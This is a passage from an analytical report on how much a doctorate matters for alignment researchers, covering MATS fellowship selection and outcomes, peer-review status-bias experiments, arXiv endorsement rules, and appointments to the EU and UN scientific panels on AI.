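A PhD could still raise the research score, but MATS adjusted that score for relevance. It multiplied the score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the research they wanted to do, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. On an invented ten-point scale, a particle physicist who scored 9 for research in a distant field would end up with 5.4, while a self-taught applicant who scored 6 for alignment projects would keep the full 6.

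When a language model does the first screening, no hurried recruiter is looking for "PhD" on a CV, though mentors might look for it when they review the remaining applications. The model may also be biased, for instance by scoring a project higher when the applicant has a PhD. MATS could test this by scoring the same applications with and without the degree.

In practice, applicants also need some tangible research output, according to the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. Like a request for publications, this requirement favours doctoral students.

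In 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, according to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Of the 687 people who expressed interest in theory, 36 (5.2%) received an offer, slightly below the 6.4% for people interested in experimental work. Applicants could choose several areas, so some of the 36 may have received offers for work in other areas.

### Whether education predicts how fellows do

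MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether information in fellows' applications predicts mentors' ratings of their technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In the seventh cohort, a coding test, level of education and a measure of technical background together explained about 8% of the variation in ratings among 57 fellows, so education alone explained no more than that.

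With more predictors, including reviewers' scores for publications and research independence, the analysis explained 34% of the variation in the eighth cohort and 26% in the ninth. No predictor was strong in all three cohorts. This is some evidence that people with more education did not do much better once they were in the programme.

The MATS analysis is weaker evidence about applicants in general, because it covers only people who had already been selected. If MATS accepted people without a PhD only when the rest of their application was outstanding, but was more lenient with people who had one, the two groups of fellows might do equally well even if applicants with PhDs were better on average. The coding test may illustrate the problem. It predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them, which MATS treats as a reason to give the test less weight. But this may be because hardly anyone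 with a low score got in, leaving too few weak programmers for the test to identify.

Mentors' ratings are also subjective, and knowing that a fellow has a PhD may influence a mentor. Publications are a more independent measure. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses education and other features to predict which fellows would publish after the programme. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the reviewers' score for earlier publications was the strongest predictor, ahead of education. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the models would correctly identify the one who published about three times in four. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis tested each model on the same fellows used to build it. The samples were also small, with 21 fellows in one cohort and 87 in the other.

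A lab that wants people who will publish should therefore look at their papers before their degrees.

### Where fellows go afterwards

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines these figures as 78%, but only the 49% had found a job or an internship.

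Alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. If none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, the true figure would be about 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%.

About 14 of the 72 had PhDs. That is too few to learn much from comparing their employment rate with that of the other 58, because a gap of less than about 30 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance.

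A fellowship can lead to a PhD as well as replace one. MATS followed a later group, the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension of the programme in spring 2024. By that December, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, and 22% were pursuing a PhD. In the other direction, one person in the 2024 alumni survey was about to pause a PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic.

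*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collects over 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and finds on a preliminary count that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Several of the fellowships specialise in policy or journalism, so the figure is not specific to alignment research.

Anthropic's fellowship leads to jobs at the company more directly. In an April 2026 advertisement, Anthropic (2026) said that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received full-time offers, and that over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort had produced papers. The fellowship is open to people "regardless of previous experience" and does not require the bachelor's degree or equivalent that Anthropic requires of permanent staff, so someone without a degree can spend four months working with the people who might hire them. The advertisement does not list fellows' degrees, so the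 offer rate could mean that the fellowship gives people without PhDs a real chance, or that Anthropic mostly selects fellows who could have got a job there anyway.

A fellowship may also work as a credential. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, but they suggest that the title of MATS fellow has value apart from the training, as a doctorate may. Someone without a PhD could use it to get past a first screen.

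### Research leads and pay

A lab could hire people with PhDs in proportion to their share of applicants and still favour them for promotion. 80,000 Hours and Gleave both think most research leads have PhDs, but neither gives a count. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 50 of them with PhDs, and nine of its ten team leads have one. Then 18% of the researchers with PhDs lead a team, compared with 2% of the others. Someone who read only on the lab's careers page that about half of its researchers have PhDs would not see this difference.

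Such a gap may not be due to the degree. Leads tend to be older and have more research experience, and people with PhDs have usually been doing research for longer. Testing whether the degree itself mattered would require comparing people who had spent equally long in research and joined the lab at about the same time.

Formal rank also doesn't reflect some kinds of leadership. Anthropic says that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, and that engineers have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. If so, an engineer there can lead a project without having a PhD or managing a team.

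Anthropic advertises a single weekly stipend of $3,850 for its American fellows, with no higher rate for those with PhDs. Pay for permanent staff is harder to compare because it usually rises with seniority. If a PhD helps people get promoted, those who have one could earn more on average even if everyone at the same level earns the same.

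## Experiments on how an author's or speaker's status changes judgement

In several experiments, reviewers judged research more favourably when they could see that it came from a famous author or a prestigious institution. In the most striking experiment, 65% of reviewers wanted to reject a finance paper when they saw a junior researcher's name on it, compared with 23% when they saw a Nobel laureate's. Other experiments found much smaller effects or none. None of these experiments varied whether the author had a doctorate, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a PhD matters.

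### What a random name can show

If journals accept more papers from well-known researchers, reviewers may be favouring the names, or those researchers may be writing better papers. An experimenter can separate these explanations by sending the same paper to many reviewers and choosing at random which name each of them sees. The text is identical, so its quality cannot explain a difference in the verdicts, and random assignment spreads strict and lenient reviewers roughly evenly across the groups. Any difference larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the name.

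Such an experiment measures how much weight reviewers give to an author's name, but not whether they give it too much. A reviewer who cannot check every step of a proof may reasonably trust it more if the author has proved ten good theorems before. Finding out whether that trust was excessive would require checking later which papers turned out to be right.

### A conference that hid names from half its reviewers

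*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The experiment randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups. One group could see authors' names and affiliations in the reviewing system (single-blind), and the other could not (double-blind). Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group.

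The analysis estimated how facts about a paper's authors changed the odds of a positive review from a reviewer who could see their names. It controlled for quality using the score that the double-blind reviewers gave the same paper.

| Fact about the authors | Papers | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | 95% interval | Chance for an average paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the facts in the model | – | 1 | – | 14% |
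| Someone from a top company | 90 | 2.10 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 25% |
| A famous author | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.5 | 21% |
| Top university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.1 to 2.3 | 20% |
| Most authors from academic institutions | 370 | 1.07 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 15% |

The intervals and the last column were calculated from the published coefficients. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, and the top universities were the top 50 in a world ranking for computer science. Authors counted as famous if they had at least 100 publications and the conference had accepted at least three of their papers in earlier years.

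Reviewers who could see the authors' names gave similar average scores to those who could not. However, they offered to review fewer papers, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9, and their choices leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may therefore have differed in how interested they were in the papers they read.

The analysis also had only a rough measure of each paper's quality, the average score from its double-blind reviewers. Two such reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was only 0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, some of that extra quality will look like an effect of fame.

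For instance, suppose half of famous authors' papers deserve acceptance, compared with a fifth of everyone else's, and that any reviewer judges correctly 85% of the time. If one double-blind reviewer says yes to a paper and the other says no, their verdicts cancel out, and the chance that the paper deserves acceptance is still a half or a fifth. A third reviewer who ignored names would then favour 50% of the famous authors' disputed papers and 29% of the others. That gap is bigger than the one in the table, even though no reviewer is biased. These invented numbers probably exaggerate the difference in quality, but they show how the conference's multipliers could be too high.

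### A Nobel laureate and his former student

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem by using a single paper that two of the experimenters, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua had 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so the affiliation was the same whichever name appeared.

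The editor of a finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper, and 534 people wrote a report. They knew that their review would be part of a study but not what the study was about. The cleanest comparison is among 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. After agreeing to review the paper, they received a manuscript with Inoua's name, Smith's name or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Agreed that the data supported the conclusions |
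|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% | 21% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% | 36% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% | 58% |

The last column is the most worrying because the author's name greatly changed reviewers' answers about whether the data support the conclusions, which they are supposed to judge from the paper. A reviewer might reasonably use an author's reputation to guess whether the data are honest or whether a line of work will matter.

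Reputation also affected how many people were willing to read the paper. Among people who replied to an invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

Many journals that show reviewers the author's name also put it in the invitation. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were milder than those who learned his name later, perhaps because people inclined to dismiss an unknown author had declined. Once Huber and colleagues took this into account, the version naming Inoua still did somewhat worse than the anonymous one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The version naming Smith kept its advantage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fame helps than that obscurity hurts. But when a conference has a fixed number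 of places, favouring famous authors leaves fewer places for everyone else.

These results come from reviews of one paper in one field, and they compare two authors with extremely different status. The effect might also be smaller for a paper whose quality was more obvious. Nearly half of the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject this one, so many of them could plausibly have decided either way.

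### Smaller effects and null results

An author's institution seems to matter less than a Nobel Prize. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied whether the author's country and university had high or low status. They found only weak evidence that either made a difference. The sample was far larger than in the finance experiment. But the scientists were rating short abstracts in a survey rather than deciding whether a journal should publish a full paper, so they may have had less reason to look for clues about the author.

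Earlier experiments, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, also had mixed results. In the late 1980s, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Hiding the names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions. Authors at middle-ranking institutions or outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were, which suggests that anonymous review does not always help outsiders. Some of the economists outside academia may have benefited from the names of well-known employers, such as central banks.

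Okike and colleagues sent an invented study of communication in operating rooms to 256 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal, and 119 of them reviewed it. The supposed authors were two former presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw those names judged the study significantly more favourably than those who didn't.

The best-known experiment is also one of the weakest. Peters and Ceci took twelve papers by researchers at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them, under made-up names and institutions, to the journals that had already published them. Nine reached full review without anyone noticing that they were resubmissions, and the journals rejected eight of them. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under their original names as a control, and peer review is inconsistent even when the names stay the same. When the machine-learning conference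 NIPS (now NeurIPS) put some of its submissions through two parallel review processes, the results implied that a second selection would have kept only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers.

*The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, says these biases depend heavily on context. It cites medical conferences where reviewers who could see the authors favoured prestigious American institutions. It also notes that small biases can add up to large differences over many decisions. A researcher whose papers are each slightly more likely to be rejected will have a shorter publication list when she applies for a job, and the employer won't know why it is shorter.

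### From fame to the doctorate

A doctorate is a much weaker signal than a Nobel Prize, so its effect on reviewers is probably much smaller than the gap between Smith and Inoua. *Pandora's Box* describes Inoua as a former PhD student of Smith's, which suggests that both had doctorates. If so, Inoua's PhD did not make up for being unknown, since about two-thirds of the reviewers who saw Inoua's name recommended rejecting the paper.

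Computer science reviewers rarely see an author's degree, because papers usually list only names and affiliations. At the web search conference, the largest multiplier was for papers with an author from a top company. If reviewers of alignment papers behave similarly, a Google researcher without a PhD would get most of the benefit of status, while a researcher with a PhD at an unknown nonprofit would get little. The finding that academic institutions had no clear advantage over other employers is mildly encouraging for people at nonprofits, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

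In the conference's analysis, having a famous author had about the same effect as improving the paper by 0.6 standard deviations. Theorists may be more exposed to such a bias because reviewers cannot always check a proof. But a reviewer who can follow the proof may rely less on the author's name than one who assesses an experiment and has to take the data on trust.

A direct test would follow the design of the finance experiment, giving some reviewers a short author biography that mentions a doctorate and others one that mentions an equally long research career without a doctorate. With about 100 reviewers per version, as in the finance experiment, the study would reliably detect only differences of around 20 percentage points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 40% to 50%, it would need nearly 400 reviewers per version. Alignment has too few theorists for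 that, so the study would have to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields.

### What double-blind review does for a theorist

Some journals in management, economics and psychology began hiding authors' names from reviewers in the mid-1970s. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* attributes the change partly to research on reviewers' bias and partly to pressure from women in academia. The main machine-learning conferences also use double-blind review, so they are a good place for a theorist without a degree to submit work.

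Double-blind review removes the credential effect from reviewers' judgement but leaves the training and selection effects. Reviewers can still mark down a self-taught theorist for lacking what a PhD teaches. For example, she may not know which earlier results they expect her to cite, or she may leave her main theorem until page nine.

Journals do not seem to lose reviewers by hiding authors' names. When the Finnish Medical Journal switched to double-blind review in 2017, the share of invitations that produced a review barely changed, from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. That is a before-and-after comparison at one small journal, but it fits the finance experiment, where an anonymous invitation attracted reviewers about as well as one that named an unknown author.

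It is harder to establish whether hiding names changes who gets published. The database conference SIGMOD adopted double-blind review in 2001. After five years, Madden and DeWitt compared how often senior researchers' papers were accepted before and after the change and found no difference. Tung reanalysed the same data with a more standard statistical test and reached the opposite conclusion. Neither analysis could rule out the influence of other changes to the conference over those years.

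Reviewers may also work out who wrote an anonymous paper. In one study that Tomkins and colleagues cite, software correctly identified who wrote 40% to 50% of anonymous papers, and 80% when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. This doesn't show how often human reviewers guess correctly, but it suggests that authors with many publications are the easiest to recognise. A well-known author may keep some of her advantage under double-blind review because reviewers recognise her subject, her style or her habit of citing herself. An unknown theorist is harder to identify, but a reviewer who knows the field's prominent theorists may notice that none of them wrote the paper.

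Preprints, which are versions of papers posted online before peer review, make it much easier for reviewers to identify authors. Reviewers can often find a preprint by searching for the paper's title. The finance experimenters kept their paper off the internet until they had collected all the reviews. Few alignment theorists would want to do that, because they rely on early comments from colleagues and may need the paper to be public when they apply for jobs. They could post the preprint under a different title with a rewritten abstract, which would at least make accidental discovery less likely.

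Blind review doesn't hide authors' names from everyone. At the web search conference, all reviewers could see the names after submitting their scores, before the discussion and the final decisions. An editor who knows the authors' names can also reject a paper without sending it to reviewers. After publication everyone sees the names, and busy readers may use them to choose what to read.

### Posting a paper on arXiv

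Most preprints in mathematics and computer science appear on arXiv, a free online repository. arXiv does not require a degree, but anyone submitting to a subject area for the first time needs an endorsement. Moderators can still refuse the paper.

Until January 2026, an email address from a university or other recognised research institution was usually enough for automatic endorsement on arXiv, so doctoral students could qualify easily while independent researchers had to find an endorser. Since 21 January 2026, newcomers with an institutional address have also had to find an endorser, who must be an established arXiv author in the field, unless they qualify automatically through earlier work. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, a researcher may qualify automatically with both an institutional address and a registered claim to a paper that a co-author submitted.

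An arXiv endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the field between three months and five years earlier. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, to make sure the paper suits the subject area, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the field's basic facts. They do not have to check that the work is correct. A doctorate is not a factor, so someone with a PhD in particle physics who turned to alignment theory would need an endorser in the new field, just like someone who had never been to university.

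In practice, doctoral students still have an advantage because most have a supervisor who can endorse them. A mentor on a fellowship programme could do the same. A theorist who works alone has to write to strangers. Some refuse all such requests, and others want to see a full draft first. The January change therefore made a university email address less useful and knowing an established author more useful.

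Some independent researchers object to the rule. In *Open Letter* (2026), one of them says they asked arXiv for a disability accommodation and were told "we cannot make exceptions". The letter is self-published and gives one side of the dispute, so it doesn't show how often the rule keeps good work out.

Another restriction matters to theorists whose work consists of arguments without proofs or experiments. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only if they have already passed peer review at a journal or conference, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Position papers argue for a view, as does quite a lot of conceptual writing about alignment. The Decoder reported that arXiv blamed a flood of AI-generated review articles and said the rule was not really new, because moderators had previously accepted review articles and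 position papers only at their discretion. The rule applies to authors with and without degrees, but an unknown author may depend on arXiv to reach readers, while a professor can usually reach them without it.

arXiv has also become stricter about how authors use AI. In May 2026, it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers containing clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as a chatbot's offer to make more changes. After the ban, they must get their work through peer review before they can post it on arXiv again, according to Maruccia (2026). A theorist with no co-author to catch such a slip should be especially careful.

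arXiv's latest change limits each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that arXiv introduced the limit on 1 October as a stopgap, after monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. It will rarely affect theorists, who may take months to write one paper.

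The growth in submissions could affect theorists more than the limit does. Alignment employers often accept publications in place of a doctorate, but publications become a weaker signal as AI tools make it easier to produce a plausible-looking paper. If readers give less weight to unreviewed papers, they may rely more on peer review, recommendations from people they trust, or degrees. It is too early to say which, but recommendations seem the most likely because managers in the field already prefer them.

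### Officials and legislators

Most participants in these experiments were researchers judging work close to their own fields. Officials and legislators usually know less about the subject, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation.

Some experiments have studied people as readers of research instead of as referees. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes one by Harris and colleagues, who disguised it as a speed-reading survey. Participants rated the same abstracts twice, once with a high-income country as the source and once with a low-income one. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the strength of the evidence 1.35 points higher for the high-income country, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the relevance of the research about 4.5 points higher for the high-income country.

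A doctorate might similarly affect whether an official reads a report more than whether she believes it. The finance experiment is consistent with this, since more people agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith. An official with thirty reports on her desk has to choose which to read. But she may choose by the organisation on the cover or a colleague's recommendation, without learning what degrees the authors have.

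There are good reasons to expect status to matter more to officials than to reviewers, besides officials' difficulty in following a proof. A witness at a hearing states her title and employer before testifying, while a reviewer of a computing paper may never learn whether its author has a PhD. Officials also have to defend their choices. A civil servant convinced by a theorist without a PhD may still prefer to quote one with a PhD, because her minister or a journalist might ask about the theorist's qualifications.

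Other differences would make the degree matter less. Officials can ask technical staff for a second opinion and can question an adviser over several meetings. They also care about things a reviewer ignores, such as whether a recommendation is practical and whether the adviser has a financial interest in it.

Results from the general public would need even more caution. A survey respondent who reads one article has no staff to consult and no decision to defend. A title might impress her more than it would an experienced official who regularly hears experts contradict each other, or she might not care about it because nothing depends on her answer. The effect could well have the same direction in both groups, but its size among the public is a poor guide to its size among officials.

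## Whom regulators and legislatures appoint and hear

The European Union's scientific panel on AI accepts experts without a doctorate, and its vice-chair appears to be one of them. But most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, so most of them probably have PhDs. Legislatures and the UN Security Council have no similar entry requirements for speakers, and they often invite people because of the position they hold.

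### What the EU's scientific panel can do

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A panel of independent experts advises the office and national authorities on how to test these models and which are especially risky.

The panel also has two powers besides giving advice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). First, it can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. After an alert, the Commission can request documents from the developer, evaluate the model and ask for changes. Second, the panel can ask the Commission to request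 information from a developer.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60. A request for information needs a third, or 20, and the AI Office can still refuse it. A member without a doctorate has the same vote as Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, who is also on the panel.

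### The entry rules

The regulation requires members to have up-to-date expertise related to AI, to be independent from AI providers, to be impartial, and to be able to work diligently and accurately. It doesn't mention a degree and leaves the detailed criteria to each call for applications.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) introduced the PhD criterion. Applicants needed "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience", as well as professional experience and a proven scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. Because the PhD criterion comes from the call, the Commission could drop it from a later one without amending the regulation. Members' terms last two years from June 2026, so the Commission may have to decide by 2028 whether to keep the criterion, unless it renews their terms.

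The European Commission wrote in its press release *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) that experts "must have a PhD or equivalent experience". This is a minimum requirement, like Google DeepMind's and unlike OpenAI's. The Commission did not define "equivalent" or say whether the experience had to be in research.

The requirement for scientific impact probably excludes more people than the PhD clause, because it applies to everyone. A recent graduate whose thesis nobody has cited meets the PhD clause but may fail the impact requirement. Someone without the degree whose paper changed how labs test their models could well meet both. The PhD must also be "in a relevant area", so a particle physicist who has moved into alignment might have to rely on equivalent experience, just like someone who never went to graduate school.

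The Commission listed eight areas of expertise and asked applicants to show evidence of at least one. Alignment counts as relevant expertise because one of the areas, "emergent systemic risks", includes misalignment, deceptive behaviour and loss of control.

Applicants could also submit a statement from a public authority in an EU country, or in Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, attesting to their scientific expertise. For someone without a PhD, such a statement might partly substitute for the degree. But the authority has to know of the person's work first, and it may rely on credentials when deciding whom to vouch for.

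Elena, the invented Argentine theorist with two years of university, four years of paid research and six papers, would have a better chance under these rules than under the American H-1B visa rules, because the Commission doesn't require a bachelor's degree. Her four years of full-time research are about as long as a European doctorate. Her problem would be proving impact. If a few dozen theorists had read her papers and no lab had used them, an official would have little evidence of it, and she probably couldn't get a European ministry to write in support of her.

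The first screen may also have been hurried. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), and each could send a two-page statement and a CV of about four pages, so the Commission may have received some 6,000 pages. Officials with that much to read may have used the PhD as a shortcut, as a hurried recruiter might.

### Who got in

The European Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes them as having experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, but does not mention degrees. More than 1,000 people applied for the 60 places, so fewer than 6% succeeded.

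According to the European Commission, most members work in academia. The others work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. The Commission publishes the members' biographies but does not say how many of them have doctorates.

The academic majority suggests that a high share of the members have PhDs, but the exact share can't be worked out from it. Two invented 60-member panels would both fit the Commission's description. In one, 38 of the 40 academics and half of the other 20 members have PhDs, which makes 48 people, or 80%. In the other, 30 of the 32 academics have PhDs and two are still doctoral students. A quarter of the remaining 28 members also have PhDs, which makes 37 people, or 62%.

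Some members of the panel certainly have doctorates. The University of Hamburg lists Judith Simon as "Prof. Dr.", and Adam Gleave has a PhD and argues that future research leads should do one. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at Cambridge, so he almost certainly has a doctorate. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, says ten of its members are on the panel.

The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, probably does not have a PhD. Bruegel's *Nicolas Moës*, a biography from when he was a research assistant at the Brussels think tank, lists a bachelor's degree from Maastricht and a master's degree (an MPhil) in economics from Oxford. He could have earned a doctorate since then, but SCAI's *Nicolas MOES* (2025), a later conference biography, calls him "an economist by training" and mentions no further degree. By then he was running The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit,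 and had helped draft the AI Act and set technical standards for AI.

Under the regulation, the members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission then appoints them. A group made up mostly of academics therefore put forward Moës, who seems to have no PhD. They may have wanted him for his knowledge of the law and his experience of running an organisation, so his selection doesn't show that they would trust him as much as a professor on whether a proof is correct.

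A full count of PhDs from the biographies should put people still studying for one in a separate group and exclude professional degrees such as a JD or an MD. A biography that doesn't mention a PhD is weak evidence that the person lacks one, especially if it is only a few lines long. In doubtful cases, a researcher could check a university's list of theses.

### Nationality, gender and independence

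The regulation calls for one to three members from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as qualified people apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 of 60, must come from those countries.

These limits applied tightly. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, as do Iceland and Norway. Seven countries have the maximum of three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Eleven members come from elsewhere, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Switzerland, and the rules allow at most 12.

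A candidate's nationality could therefore matter more than her degree. Suppose 100 Germans and five Maltese applied, and the panel included three Germans and one Maltese. Then 3% of the German applicants and 20% of the Maltese would have succeeded. Some of the 97 rejected Germans, with or without PhDs, might have got in easily with a different nationality. An American would compete with the rest of the world for a dozen places.

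Quotas could raise or lower the share of doctorates. A small country may have few specialists in advanced AI, which gives someone with an unusual background a chance. But if the Commission has to find one expert in a country of half a million people, the obvious candidate may be a computer science professor at the national university.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, disliked the quotas. He wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments were able to press the Commission to include them because the regulation needed their approval. He wanted the Commission to choose people from any country who had direct experience of testing advanced models outside the leading companies.

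He also wanted younger members, in their twenties and thirties, and warned against "a panel of retirees". Following this advice would tend to mean fewer members with PhDs, though he did not ask for that. People often finish a doctorate at around 30, so a panel with many members in their twenties would include a lot of people without one.

The Commission had to use gender as a tiebreaker, preferring the candidate whose gender had fewer members when two were equally qualified. How much this rule matters depends partly on how the Commission treats the PhD, because an official who considers equivalent experience equal to the degree will find more ties than one who quietly ranks the degree higher.

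The independence rule probably had a larger effect on the number of academics on the panel. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. This excludes everyone at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those labs employ some of the most experienced alignment researchers without doctorates, and about half of Anthropic's technical staff have no PhD. Even if the Commission ignored degrees, the rule would shift the panel's membership towards universities, where nearly all senior people have a PhD.

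Pay may have a similar effect. Members receive travel expenses, but the Commission pays them for their work only when it appoints them to a particular task at the AI Office's request. A professor can usually fit this around a salaried job, while an independent theorist living on a grant may have to ask her funder first.

### The applicants who did not get in

As with Anthropic's staff, even an exact count of members with PhDs would not show whether the degree improved an applicant's chances, because outsiders don't know how many applicants had one. People without a PhD may have applied in response to the call only if they had an outstanding record. If so, those few could have succeeded more often than applicants with a PhD.

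The Commission has the data to settle this. It could publish how many people had doctorates among the applicants, the members, and the reserve list it keeps under the regulation of people who met the criteria but did not get a place. Outsiders could then see at which stage the degree mattered. If doctorates were more common among those who met the criteria than among all applicants, that would suggest that officials had read "equivalent experience" narrowly, or that the applicants without PhDs were weaker. If they were more common among the members than on the reserve list, that would suggest that the degree still counted after everyone had passed the minimum. But the regulation requires CVs to be published only for the people appointed.

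Even complete figures would not show how much the PhD itself affected selection. Applicants with PhDs may have had better publication records, which could have helped them because the Commission had asked for scientific impact. A fair test would compare applicants with similar records, nationality and field, but 60 appointments are too few for that.

Personal networks may also have affected who joined the EU's scientific panel. The University of Cambridge's *cfi members eu scientific panel* lists three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence among the 60 panel members. The centre studies the effects of AI, so some of its researchers would be expected to qualify. But its staff may also have been more likely to hear about the call, know how to write the application and have colleagues who encouraged them to apply. A theorist with a doctorate but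 no such colleagues would have lacked this help.

### The United Nations and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a looser standard. In early 2026 the UN proposed 40 members, subject to the General Assembly's approval. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the nominees were chosen for globally recognised expertise in AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Names New Independent International Scientific Panel On AI* (2026).

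The nominees included two professors, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics and Balaraman Ravindran, who runs an AI department at IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university. Another was Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa is known for journalism rather than academic research, so the UN evidently did not restrict the panel to people with conventional scientific careers.

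A famous person without a doctorate can meet this standard more easily than the EU's, but everyone else would find it much harder. A little-known theorist with a PhD and two good papers might have some chance of joining the EU panel, but she wouldn't meet a requirement for globally recognised expertise. As in the finance experiment with the Nobel laureate's name, fame seems to help more than a doctorate.

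Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023. National governments and international organisations nominate its advisory panel, and a separate group of researchers writes the text. The author list is poor evidence of how much a PhD matters, because the report needs specialists in many subjects, and in some, such as biology, hardly anyone does research without one.

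### Hearings and briefings

Legislators have more freedom than the Commission. A committee of the US Congress can invite almost anyone to testify, and it doesn't have to set criteria or consider applications. The majority party usually picks most of the witnesses and the minority picks the rest, so what a witness is likely to say matters as well as her expertise.

Witnesses at two well-known Senate hearings on AI had a range of academic credentials. In May 2023, a subcommittee heard Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who left university without a degree; Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who was IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired professor with a PhD. In July, the same subcommittee heard Bengio, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, all of whom have doctorates.

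Four of these six witnesses had a PhD. Altman, Montgomery and Amodei ran or represented companies, and of those three only Amodei had a doctorate. The other three were all professors with doctorates. Six people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but a degree plausibly matters more for witnesses without a company behind them, because they need some other reason for the committee to call them.

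Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Amodei has a PhD and Altman has no degree, but diplomats had reason to listen to both because their companies build some of the most powerful AI systems. Few theorists run anything a government needs to know about, so they can't count on being heard for the same reason.

The EU also has a separate body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose members come from companies, civil society and universities and speak partly for those groups. In November 2026 it elected two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The deputy director of a civil-liberties organisation represents non-commercial views, and an executive at a Portuguese AI company represents commercial ones. A theorist at a nonprofit might find it easier to be heard as her organisation's representative on such a body than to prove her own scientific impact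 to the Commission.

Researchers could study American hearings more systematically by counting doctorates among the witnesses on AI. This would be straightforward for House hearings, because House committees normally require witnesses from outside government to submit a CV, which the committees publish. But nobody publishes a list of the people a committee considered and did not invite, so the count would have the same gap as the EU's records.

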